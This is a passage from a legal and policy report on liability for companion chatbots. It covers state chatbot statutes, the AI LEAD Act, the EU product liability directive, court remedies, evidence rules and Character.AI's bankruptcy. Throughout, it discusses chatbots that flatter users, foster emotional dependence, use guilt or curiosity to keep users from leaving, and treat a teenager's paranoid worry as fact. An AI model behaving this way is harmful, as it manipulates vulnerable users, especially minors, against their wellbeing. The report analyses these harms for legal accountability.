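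Vagueness is also a problem for a duty that a jury defines after the event. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned a verdict against a church that had picketed near a soldier's funeral, partly because jurors asked to decide whether speech is "outrageous" may punish opinions they dislike. Jurors asked to decide whether a chatbot is "too warm" would have no more precise a standard. *Snyder* also helps plaintiffs a little, because the Court stressed that the pickets addressed public issues and said that purely private speech often receives less protection. The conversations in the chatbot lawsuits were highly private.

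Strict scrutiny would require better evidence than there is now. California lost *Brown* partly because its studies showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression, not causation. The experiments on sycophancy are stronger, since researchers randomly assigned people to different replies. But a court would want evidence of a much more serious harm than a reluctance to apologize before it let a jury decide how warm a chatbot's replies may be.

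## Statutes that regulate the same features

A legislature can set a fixed standard for chatbot features, which jurors lack when they have to decide whether a chatbot is "too warm". In a design-defect case over a missing break reminder, the two sides argue about how many injuries reminders prevent and how much they annoy people. If a statute requires a reminder every three hours, the jury mainly has to decide whether one appeared. Several states have passed such laws since 2025, but many of their rules require only "reasonable measures", so the two sides would still have much of the same argument.

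### California and New York

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker advertises it. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or similar work, but many people also use ChatGPT for company. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned before the bill became law that it could cover even business assistants that people also use socially. Persistent memory makes coverage more likely because it helps a chatbot sustain a relationship.

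An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish the details, and refer users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must always make that disclosure and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing interaction to take a break. The law has no rule on memory, warmth or unprompted messages, and it does not limit hours of use.

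The reminder would have done little for Adam Raine even if the law had been in force in 2025. On a day when he used ChatGPT for nearly four hours, he would have received one reminder if he chatted continuously and none if he split the time into two equal sessions. The law would also have required OpenAI to send the reminder only if it knew he was a minor.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations. If each missed reminder counts as one, a ten-hour session without any reminders would lead to $3,000 in damages. A fault that skipped one reminder for each of 100,000 teenagers could lead to $100 million, if each of them could show that it injured them.

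A bill to amend these duties passed an Assembly committee by 12 votes to 1 on July 1, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

New York's companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to a crisis service. Users of any age must also receive a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, according to the rule reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), but it need not suggest a break. The attorney general enforces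 the law.

New York's notice addresses the mistaken belief that a chatbot is human, while California's reminder also addresses time spent chatting. Most of the people in the ChatGPT lawsuits presumably knew they were using software, so they would have learned nothing new from New York's notice.

### Washington and Oregon

Two laws that take effect on January 1, 2027 cover features much closer to those in the lawsuits. Washington's governor signed *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Oregon's governor signed *Senate Bill 1546* a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. Both laws require operators to take reasonable measures against certain ways of engaging minors.

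| Feature | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"; imitating a romantic partner | Statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user" or romantic interest |
| Unprompted messages | "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" | No direct rule |
| Discouraging a user from leaving | Simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" | "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy |
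| Long use | "statements designed to discourage taking breaks"; a notice every hour that the chatbot is not human | Rewards aimed at "maximizing the time during which the user engages"; a break reminder every three hours |

These rules would cover several of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested on people saying goodbye, such as a companion's claim that it needs the user. They may not cover the most effective reply, a hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say. The hint arouses curiosity, not guilt or sympathy, so Oregon's rule on goodbyes does not seem to apply. Washington's rule is more likely to cover it as a statement that discourages a break, but the state would have to treat the hint as a way of prolonging an emotional relationship.

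Washington's rule on return prompts also has a limit. It would probably prohibit a message telling a lonely teenager that her companion is waiting for her, but it might not cover a notification about a film soundtrack, even one sent at two in the morning.

Oregon's law includes memory in its definition of an "artificial intelligence companion", which covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these three features with "and", a company could try to avoid the whole law by removing one of them. OpenAI could also argue that it did not design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. Washington's definition, like California's, requires only that the chatbot be able to sustain a relationship.

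The states also differ on what an operator must know about a user's age before extra duties apply. California's apply if the operator knows the user is a minor. Washington's also cover chatbots directed to minors, and Oregon's also cover cases where the operator "has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. In Oregon, a stored note about tenth-grade homework could give the operator that reason.

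The rules on engagement leave much more room for dispute than a fixed interval for notices does. A jury in Washington might have to decide whether praise was "excessive", what the company designed the praise to do, and whether its precautions were reasonable. Answering those questions also requires reading the conversation, so the rules on praise and affection would face the same First Amendment objections as a lawsuit over tone. The hourly notice is easier to defend because it applies whatever the chatbot and the user are discussing.

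The official texts provide statutory damages in California and Oregon, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California and Washington as the states that have them. Oregon allows the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Washington makes a violation an unfair practice under its Consumer Protection Act. Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* notes that a judge can triple a private plaintiff's damages, up to $25,000. But the Consumer Protection Act lets people sue only for injury to their "business or property". A family could perhaps recover subscription fees under it, but would need an ordinary tort claim to recover for a death.

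### Breaking a statute and complying with one

Breach of a statute can help a plaintiff who sues for negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law and the breach caused an injury of the kind the law was meant to prevent, to someone the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

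Suppose a chatbot never refers a suicidal 15-year-old to a crisis line, and he later harms himself. His injury is plainly of the kind California's SB 243 was meant to prevent. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in responses to self-harm. If the company's only breach was instead a missing break reminder, and the boy crashed a car after chatting all night, the company could argue that lawmakers did not have road accidents in mind. An adult could not rely on the missing reminder, because the law requires it only for minors.

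The presumption applies only after the plaintiff establishes causation. The Raines cannot use SB 243, because it took effect after their son died.

Some states give a breach less weight. In Washington, jurors may treat the breach of a statute as evidence of negligence, but the breach does not establish negligence by itself, except in a few cases such as drunk driving.

Complying with a statute is usually not a complete defense. The duties in California's SB 243 are expressly "cumulative" and do not relieve an operator of duties under any other law. Oregon's clause is narrower and provides only that a recovery under the act does not relieve an operator of its other duties, but nothing in the act makes compliance a defense to a tort claim.

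Compliance can still persuade a jury. A company that displayed every required reminder could argue that lawmakers had studied the problem and chosen a three-hour interval. A plaintiff could answer that lawmakers were setting a minimum, and that the same company shows teenagers in Washington a reminder every hour. The company would then have difficulty arguing that more frequent reminders were impractical in California. Strict rules in one state may therefore help plaintiffs elsewhere prove a reasonable alternative design.

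### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 2937, a federal products liability law for AI, on September 29, 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced" on August 30, 2026 (*AI LEAD Act*).

The bill would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. It defines a "covered product" as an AI system, which includes any software that uses machine learning or similar methods to make or assist with predictions, recommendations or decisions. "Design" includes the choice of training data, the training and testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A company could therefore no longer argue that a flattering manner was outside the design because nobody had asked for it. The bill also defines harm to include emotional distress.

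The design-defect standard closely follows the Restatement (Third). A plaintiff would have to prove a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". This is less favorable to plaintiffs than *Barker*, which can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

However, the bill's alternative-design requirement refers to the provision on failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability has a separate paragraph, which requires the plaintiff to prove a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a strict liability claim doesn't require an alternative design, which is the reverse of what most product lawyers would expect.

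The bill also has the clearest rule on how statutes affect a defect claim. A product that violates an applicable product safety law would be defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. Compliance would count in the company's favor but would not rule out a defect. The bill does not specify whether a statute such as SB 243 counts as a product safety law.

The bill would let states keep stronger protections, so California plaintiffs might still be able to rely on *Barker*. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. The law would also apply to injuries that happened before Congress passed it if the lawsuit was filed afterwards, which National Law Review says may raise due process problems. The sponsors say in the bill's findings that it does not implicate expressive speech, but Congress cannot remove a First Amendment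 defense by saying so. The bill does not mention Section 230.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Other proposals in Congress would weaken the states' role. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal state statutes, and the federal legislation it called for would exempt child-safety laws.

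On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably block a state law against training on users' approval but not rules about break reminders and goodbyes, which concern the operation of a finished product.

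A Senate draft goes further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on September 14 that negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. How it treats ordinary tort law would matter most to injured users. If Congress overrode companion-chatbot statutes but left negligence and products liability law in place, design-defect lawsuits would become more important because they would be the main state-law remedy left. If the federal duty replaced state tort claims and only the government could enforce it, plaintiffs could not use most current theories in new cases.

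### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must pass national laws to implement it by that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

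Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so almost every early case about a chatbot that has been available for years could involve a dispute over which rules apply. The new directive treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. Unless other product safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A new model or a rebuilt memory system might qualify, though a minor update would not.

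Software is a product under the directive, even when supplied through the cloud or by subscription, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "a software-based service" would not help it much in Europe. Under the directive's preamble, however, "information is not" a product, and the content of media files and e-books is excluded. The EU's highest court had already decided a case similar to *Winter* in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will probably cite that case and argue that its chatbot's replies are information too.

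The directive covers psychological injury if it is "medically recognised". The preamble describes this as harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require therapy or other treatment. Depression or psychosis could qualify, but loneliness or grief over a discontinued chatbot probably would not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but it depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what ordinary users actually expect, so a judge can still apply it when the technology is unfamiliar. The court must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features". According to the preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable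 for any resulting harm. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe. A court may not find a defect solely because a better version exists, so a plaintiff could not win just by pointing to OpenAI's newer memory system.

The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition. Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to an opponent's documents, so this is a bigger change for Europeans. A court must presume certain facts in the following situations, though the company can rebut each presumption.

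| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose required evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely and too difficult to prove |

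The preamble lists machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to establish that difficulty.

As in the United States, obeying safety rules is not a general defense. A company escapes liability on that ground only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defense.

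### One injury under two laws

Suppose a company launches a chatbot with persistent memory in early 2027. A 17-year-old tells it that her friends may be talking about her, and the memory software records that they are plotting against her. For three months the software adds that note to every new chat, and the chatbot's replies treat the plot as real. She spends two weeks in a psychiatric hospital but has no physical injury. None of her chats lasts more than an hour.

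| Issue | California | EU member state applying the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| Does psychological injury alone count? | Uncertain, and often not | Yes, if doctors recognize it |
| Did the company break a specific rule on memory? | No, SB 243 has none | The directive itself has none |
| Who must prove that the design was bad? | The company, under the risk-utility test, once she proves causation | She must, unless the court presumes a defect |
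| Can the company argue that nobody could have known of the danger? | Not against strict liability under *Barker* | Yes, unless national law removes the defense |
| Main defense based on words | The First Amendment | Information is not a product |

In California, SB 243 would not support the plaintiff's claim about the chatbot's memory, and she was never entitled to a break reminder. If the judge followed the 2023 social media ruling, she would also lose her strict liability claim and have to sue for negligence. Negligence law restricts recovery for purely emotional harm, so she might lose before anyone examined how the memory worked.

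A European court would be more likely to reach that question. She could demand the stored notes and argue that the software had recorded a worry as a fact and repeated it. The directive's preamble refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", which fits that process better than a single bad reply. The company would point out that the model's training never changed, so the chatbot had not learned anything. She could answer that the product as a whole had acquired information about her and therefore behaved differently. The company would also struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable, because researchers had published experiments on memory and sycophancy by 2026.

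The difference on causation is smaller than it looks, because Europe's presumption for difficult cases would mostly bring a demanding standard closer to the American one for her. Suppose the evidence shows a 60% chance that the notes caused her breakdown. That meets the usual civil standard in California. Some European courts normally require something closer to certainty, so she would need the presumption, under which a likely cause is enough. If the chance were only 40%, she would lose in California and probably in Europe too, because a 40% chance is hard to call likely.

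She might recover more in California. The directive requires compensation for material losses such as treatment and lost income, but it leaves pain and suffering to national law, and most European courts do not award punitive damages. A California jury could award both if her claim reached trial.

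## What companies have changed and what courts could order

If the 17-year-old in that example won damages, the company could pay her and leave its memory system as it was. A feature changes for other users only if the company decides to change it, agrees to do so in a settlement, or faces injunctive relief, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Most changes to chatbots so far have been the companies' own decisions.

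### Changes since the first lawsuits

The table lists the main changes that five companies announced after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and the reason each company gave.

| Date | Company and change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a notice after an hour-long session | Continuing investment in safety |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI adds break reminders to ChatGPT | Helping people control their time |
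| August 2025 | Anthropic lets some Claude models end persistently abusive chats | Mainly the possible welfare of the model |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls, including quiet hours and a switch for memory | Support for families |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI limits minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and ends it from November 25 | News reports and regulators' questions |
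| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI starts predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 | Applying teenage protections to the right accounts |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | Building a new version with parental controls |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day |
| April 2026 | Google keeps crisis help visible for the rest of a Gemini chat once it appears | Getting people to help faster |

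None of these companies said a lawsuit was the reason for its changes. This is weak evidence that lawsuits played no part, because a plaintiff could use such a statement against the company. The dates are more informative, though they show only what came first. OpenAI added break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit cannot have prompted the reminders, although Garcia's might have. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post that referred to recent "heartbreaking cases" and promised parental controls. A week later it said the work was already under way. The lawsuit may have hurried the announcement without having started the project.

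Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors followed a year of lawsuits by families. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, the families' lawyer Matthew Bergman said it was the only time in 30 years of litigation that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. The company did not describe the ban as an admission, and Bergman had an interest in treating it as one.

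Anthropic's change serves a different purpose from the forced ending that the Raines want, though the two look similar. Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI could cite that instruction as evidence that a competitor also thought it wrong to cut off a person in crisis.

Most of the changes protect minors, and few affect a chatbot's memory of adults or how warmly it talks to them. An adult such as Michael Lines would have received the break reminders but none of the protections for teenagers.

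A company can also reverse a voluntary change. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia wrote in a court notice of October 14, 2026, that Character.AI's limit on minors' chats "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time", including by a buyer of the company. They added that the limit applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors and does not cover a feature called Stories.

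### What a court could order

A court order is harder to reverse. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes what one might contain. Its eight authors work at Tech Justice Law, the University of Southern California's Neely Center, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy. They reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, including consent decrees with the Federal Trade Commission and settlements over tobacco, opioids and policing. Tech Justice Law represents plaintiffs in several chatbot lawsuits, including Garcia's. The paper discloses this role as co-counsel, and a judge should read the recommendations as partly one side's proposal.

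The framework divides remedies into three groups. Harm prevention changes the product, harm mitigation gives users tools to protect themselves, and governance changes how the company makes decisions and who checks them. Most of the measures that matter for chatbots are in the first group, though the time-management tools in the last row of the table belong to the second:

| Disputed feature | Possible order |
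|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Limit how the chatbot stores, separates and uses memories, within a session and across sessions |
| Memory used for advertising | Stop the chatbot from using what it remembers about minors to choose or present ads |
| Persona warmth | Ban designs that mimic human behavior or increase sycophancy, and give minors a default version without humanlike features |
| Replies that prolong a chat | Ban emotionally manipulative invitations to continue |
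| Long use | Provide time-management tools, and show that they work |

The paper favors changing defaults over adding optional controls because most people keep the settings they are given. It also calls for companies to prove that a safety tool reduces harm, since a tool offers no protection if users can't find it.

The main support offered for these proposals is precedent. Honda and General Motors agreed to change the design of their vehicles. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had to turn off voice and text chat for children by default. The e-cigarette company JUUL accepted limits on how much one customer could buy. The FTC made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete the facial images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them.

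These examples show that companies can be made to accept detailed changes to their products. They are much weaker evidence that the changes work, because the framework rarely reports whether injuries fell afterward. Most of the examples came from settlements, in which a company can accept terms that a judge might have refused to impose. The framework's limited evidence on effectiveness is used partly to reject popular remedies. The framework leaves out staff training because it has not been shown to change how companies design products, and it doesn't rely on consent prompts because people stop reading them.

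Some of the proposed bans would also be hard to put into an order. A federal injunction has to describe in reasonable detail what the company must do or stop doing. An order to turn memory off by default for accounts under 18 would easily meet that standard, but an order not to increase sycophancy probably would not. The framework would extend that second ban to sycophancy that a company's training choices produce unintentionally, so a company could violate the order without knowing it and face a contempt hearing. An order about training, such as a ban on rewarding replies based only on users' approval, would be easier to enforce, though it would raise the same free-speech questions as any duty about tone.

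The remedy also depends on the plaintiff's legal theory. A plaintiff who wins a negligence or strict liability claim normally receives money. The verdict for K.G.M., for example, did not require Meta or YouTube to change anything. The Raines seek their injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, and state attorneys general usually rely on consumer-protection statutes. Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise a remedy that requires years of measurement.

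### Checking whether a company complies

Under the framework, a senior compliance officer at the company would be responsible for the remedy, and an independent monitor would supervise it. The monitor could inspect internal records, interview employees and hire auditors who have no financial reason to approve what they find. The framework also includes a suggestion that a chatbot company could stop paying bonuses for increasing overnight use, just as several opioid manufacturers had to stop rewarding staff for selling more opioids.

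Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that monitors have had uneven results in police departments, and that companies tend to treat governance requirements as boxes to check. They therefore want governance to supplement product changes rather than replace them.

Their most useful proposal for chatbots may be the "universal holdout", in which a company exempts a group of users from its design changes for at least 12 months and compares them with everyone else. Suppose 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, and a series of updates raises the rate to 0.165%. In a holdout of 100,000 people, the company would expect 150 such users, compared with 165 per 100,000 among everyone else. Chance alone would vary the holdout's count by about 12, so a gap of 15 would be easy to dismiss. With a holdout of one million people, the gap would be 150 and the chance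 variation only about 39, so the increase would be hard to miss.

The method would test the combined effect of many small changes, the kind of effect OpenAI failed to notice before releasing the GPT-4o update of April 2025. But a strict holdout would deny the people in it a year of safety improvements. A court could exempt urgent fixes, although each exemption would make the comparison harder to interpret.

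Other measures would let outsiders examine the company and its product. The company would pay for independent surveys that follow users over time and for a public archive of documents from the litigation. The tobacco settlements created an archive like this, and hundreds of publications have drawn on it. The company would also promise not to sue researchers who study its product responsibly.

### Test results as evidence of knowledge

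Compulsory measurement is partly an answer to a problem that lawsuits create. A company's own research can prove that it knew of a danger, and Chapman and colleagues report that companies are ending such research to reduce their legal risk. They cite tobacco companies and social media platforms where lawyers or managers steered researchers away from sensitive subjects. Ramakrishnan predicted the same reaction to chatbot lawsuits.

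In an invented example, a company is deciding whether to test a new memory feature that has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If the feature is dangerous and nobody finds out, future injuries will cost the company $40 million in damages. A test costs $1 million, and fixing the feature costs another $5 million. Without the test, the expected cost is 30% of $40 million, or $12 million. With it, the expected cost is $1 million plus 30% of $5 million, or $2.5 million, so the company should test.

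But people may already have been injured. Suppose a bad test result would lead jurors to award them another $40 million in punitive damages. The expected cost of testing is now $1 million plus 30% of $45 million, or $14.5 million. The company saves money by not testing, even though the test and the repair would have prevented $12 million of expected harm at an expected cost of $2.5 million.

The example leaves out some reasons to test. In a negligence case, jurors can find that a company should have known of a danger, and failing to test for an obvious danger is evidence of carelessness. In California, ignorance is no defense under strict liability. A chatbot company will also collect some evidence anyway, because it needs moderation software to run the product. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid research on slow and uncertain harms such as dependence, which they would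 discover only by looking.

Publishing results carries a similar risk. The Raines' complaint, for example, uses OpenAI's own figures on GPT-4o's reliability in long conversations. A competitor that published nothing gave its opponents no such figures to quote. If every large company had to run the same tests, none could gain this advantage by staying silent.

### Later fixes as evidence

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally keeps jurors from hearing about later repairs in claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. A plaintiff may still use a later fix for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company disputes that it was.

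California's exception for strict liability comes from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A man injured in a vehicle accident blamed an aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to iron, which is stronger. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk countless further lawsuits, just to keep one plaintiff from using the change as evidence.

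| Claim and court | Can a later fix help prove the claim? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, California state court | Yes, under *Ault* |
| Negligence, California state court | No |
| Either claim, federal court | No |

The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product therefore also affects what evidence the plaintiffs can use. If Judge Schulman decides that it is, the plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding could present parental controls and age prediction as evidence that the earlier design was defective. If he decides that it isn't, they would have only their negligence claims, and the same evidence would mostly be inadmissible. It could still be admitted if OpenAI argued that such safeguards were impractical in early 2025. Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court, where Rule 407 applies even to strict liability claims.

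Both rules cover only changes made after the injury in the case. The parental controls of September 2025 came after Adam Raine's death, but neither rule would stop a plaintiff injured in 2026 from discussing them.

The *Ault* court's reasoning fits a company with hundreds of millions of users fairly well. *Ault* did not stop OpenAI from continuing to add safeguards while it faced lawsuits in California state court. A smaller company with few users and one serious lawsuit might decide differently. The retirement of GPT-4o would be weak evidence in any court, because software companies withdraw old models for many reasons.

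### The "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, worries about a rule that would penalize companies for adding safeguards. Courts may pay attention to his argument, published in July 2026, because he leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

The Restatement (Third) defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. The same idea covers malfunctions. For example, an airbag's maker intends it to inflate under certain physical conditions. If the airbag follows that specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned, and the plaintiff would have to challenge the design instead.

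Developers of AI safety measures often specify a result, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful reply that gets through then departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction, so the company would be strictly liable for it no matter how careful it had been. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax".

Suppose one company installs a filter that stops 95 of every 100 dangerous replies, while its rival installs nothing. The first company would be liable for five malfunctions. The rival's chatbot would produce all 100 replies, but none would count as a malfunction because the company never intended to block them. The rival's victims could still bring a design-defect claim, but they would have to prove more than the first company's victims.

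Geistfeld proposes returning to an older understanding of section 402A, the strict liability rule in the Restatement (Second). On this reading, a product is defective if it performs less safely than consumers expect, whatever the developer intended. Consumers who have received an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure would not prove a defect. The first company would be liable only if its filter worked worse than people had reason to expect.

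So far the perfection tax is mostly a theoretical danger, because the chatbot lawsuits focus on design. The Raines come closest to a malfunction claim when they argue that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened during normal use.

The solution also depends heavily on warnings. A company might be able to lower users' expectations, and its own liability, by announcing that its safeguards are unreliable, but a 15-year-old in despair is unlikely to have read the announcement. Courts would need to require warnings to reach users in a form they understand. Juries would still have to decide what people expect from an unfamiliar technology, which was the difficulty in the case of the Tesla driven by a toddler.

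### Dropping features and users

Liability can also lead companies to withdraw something useful. A company pays for the injuries its chatbot causes but collects only a small part of the benefit to other people. A teenager on a free plan may get real help while bringing in almost no revenue. If one lawsuit could cost millions, excluding all teenagers may be the cheapest option, even if most of them would be better off with access.

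Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors may well have been justified, but it is the clearest example of how a restriction could cause unrecorded harm. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Kentucky's complaint, users had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a stated age under 18. Some of those minors may have moved to services with fewer safeguards, and nobody would record the resulting harm as an effect of the ban.

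Excluding minors also affects adults, because a company has to decide who is a minor. Suppose the stated ages on those accounts were correct, and the company used an age-prediction tool that caught 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults. It would flag about 1.9 million minors and nearly a million adults, and miss about 210,000 minors. Adults could fix the mistake by proving their age, but Chapman and colleagues warn that some people lack identity documents and that face scans work less well for some racial groups. They recommend offering several ways to prove age and measuring both kinds of error.

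### When the company runs out of money

Damages and deterrence both depend on the company's ability to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, the same month Garcia's settled lawsuit was dismissed, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

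Character.AI partly blamed lawsuits this time. Its chief executive cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays 404 Media's report that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The bankruptcy is therefore not proof that design-defect lawsuits destroy AI companies.

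Character.AI held an auction at the start of December. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales still needed court approval, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8, 2026.

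The two cash payments total $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts even before bankruptcy costs. An injured user would normally be an unsecured creditor, who gets paid only after lenders with collateral and the professionals running the case. If $30 million remained for unsecured creditors who were owed $60 million in total, a family with an $8 million claim would receive $4 million. Liability insurance could add to that if the company had bought enough.

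The family usually could not collect the rest from the new owner. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer can then run the same app without being liable for injuries that happened before the sale, unless it agrees to be. This makes claims against other defendants more valuable, so a family suing a failing startup has a strong reason to look for a company that supplied the startup's model. Garcia had also sued Google, which could afford to pay.

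Limited assets also weaken deterrence before any bankruptcy. Suppose a startup with $45 million in assets has a chatbot with a 10% chance of causing $200 million in harm. A $6 million safeguard that cut the chance to 5% would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. But the startup can't lose more than its $45 million, so the safeguard is worth only 5% of that, or $2.25 million, to its owners, and they will probably leave it out. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It does not apply in the same way to Google or Meta, which can pay almost any likely award. Tort law may therefore have the least influence on small companion apps, which have some of the warmest personas. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could charge more for an app without safeguards.

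The sale also tested whether safety changes survive a change of owner. The attorneys general wanted any buyer to keep restrictions on minors' open-ended chats, adopt better age checks and provide crisis safeguards. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 6 that the draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions they had set. The company later announced that minors' accounts and data would not go to the buyer, and said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety standards. A term in the court's sale order would be much easier to enforce than that commitment.

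Removing the accounts leaves in place any models trained on their data. On November 20, the attorneys general asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. They cited FTC orders requiring companies to destroy algorithms built from improperly collected data, including one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over its app for children. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because a model can retain personal information after the original chats are deleted.
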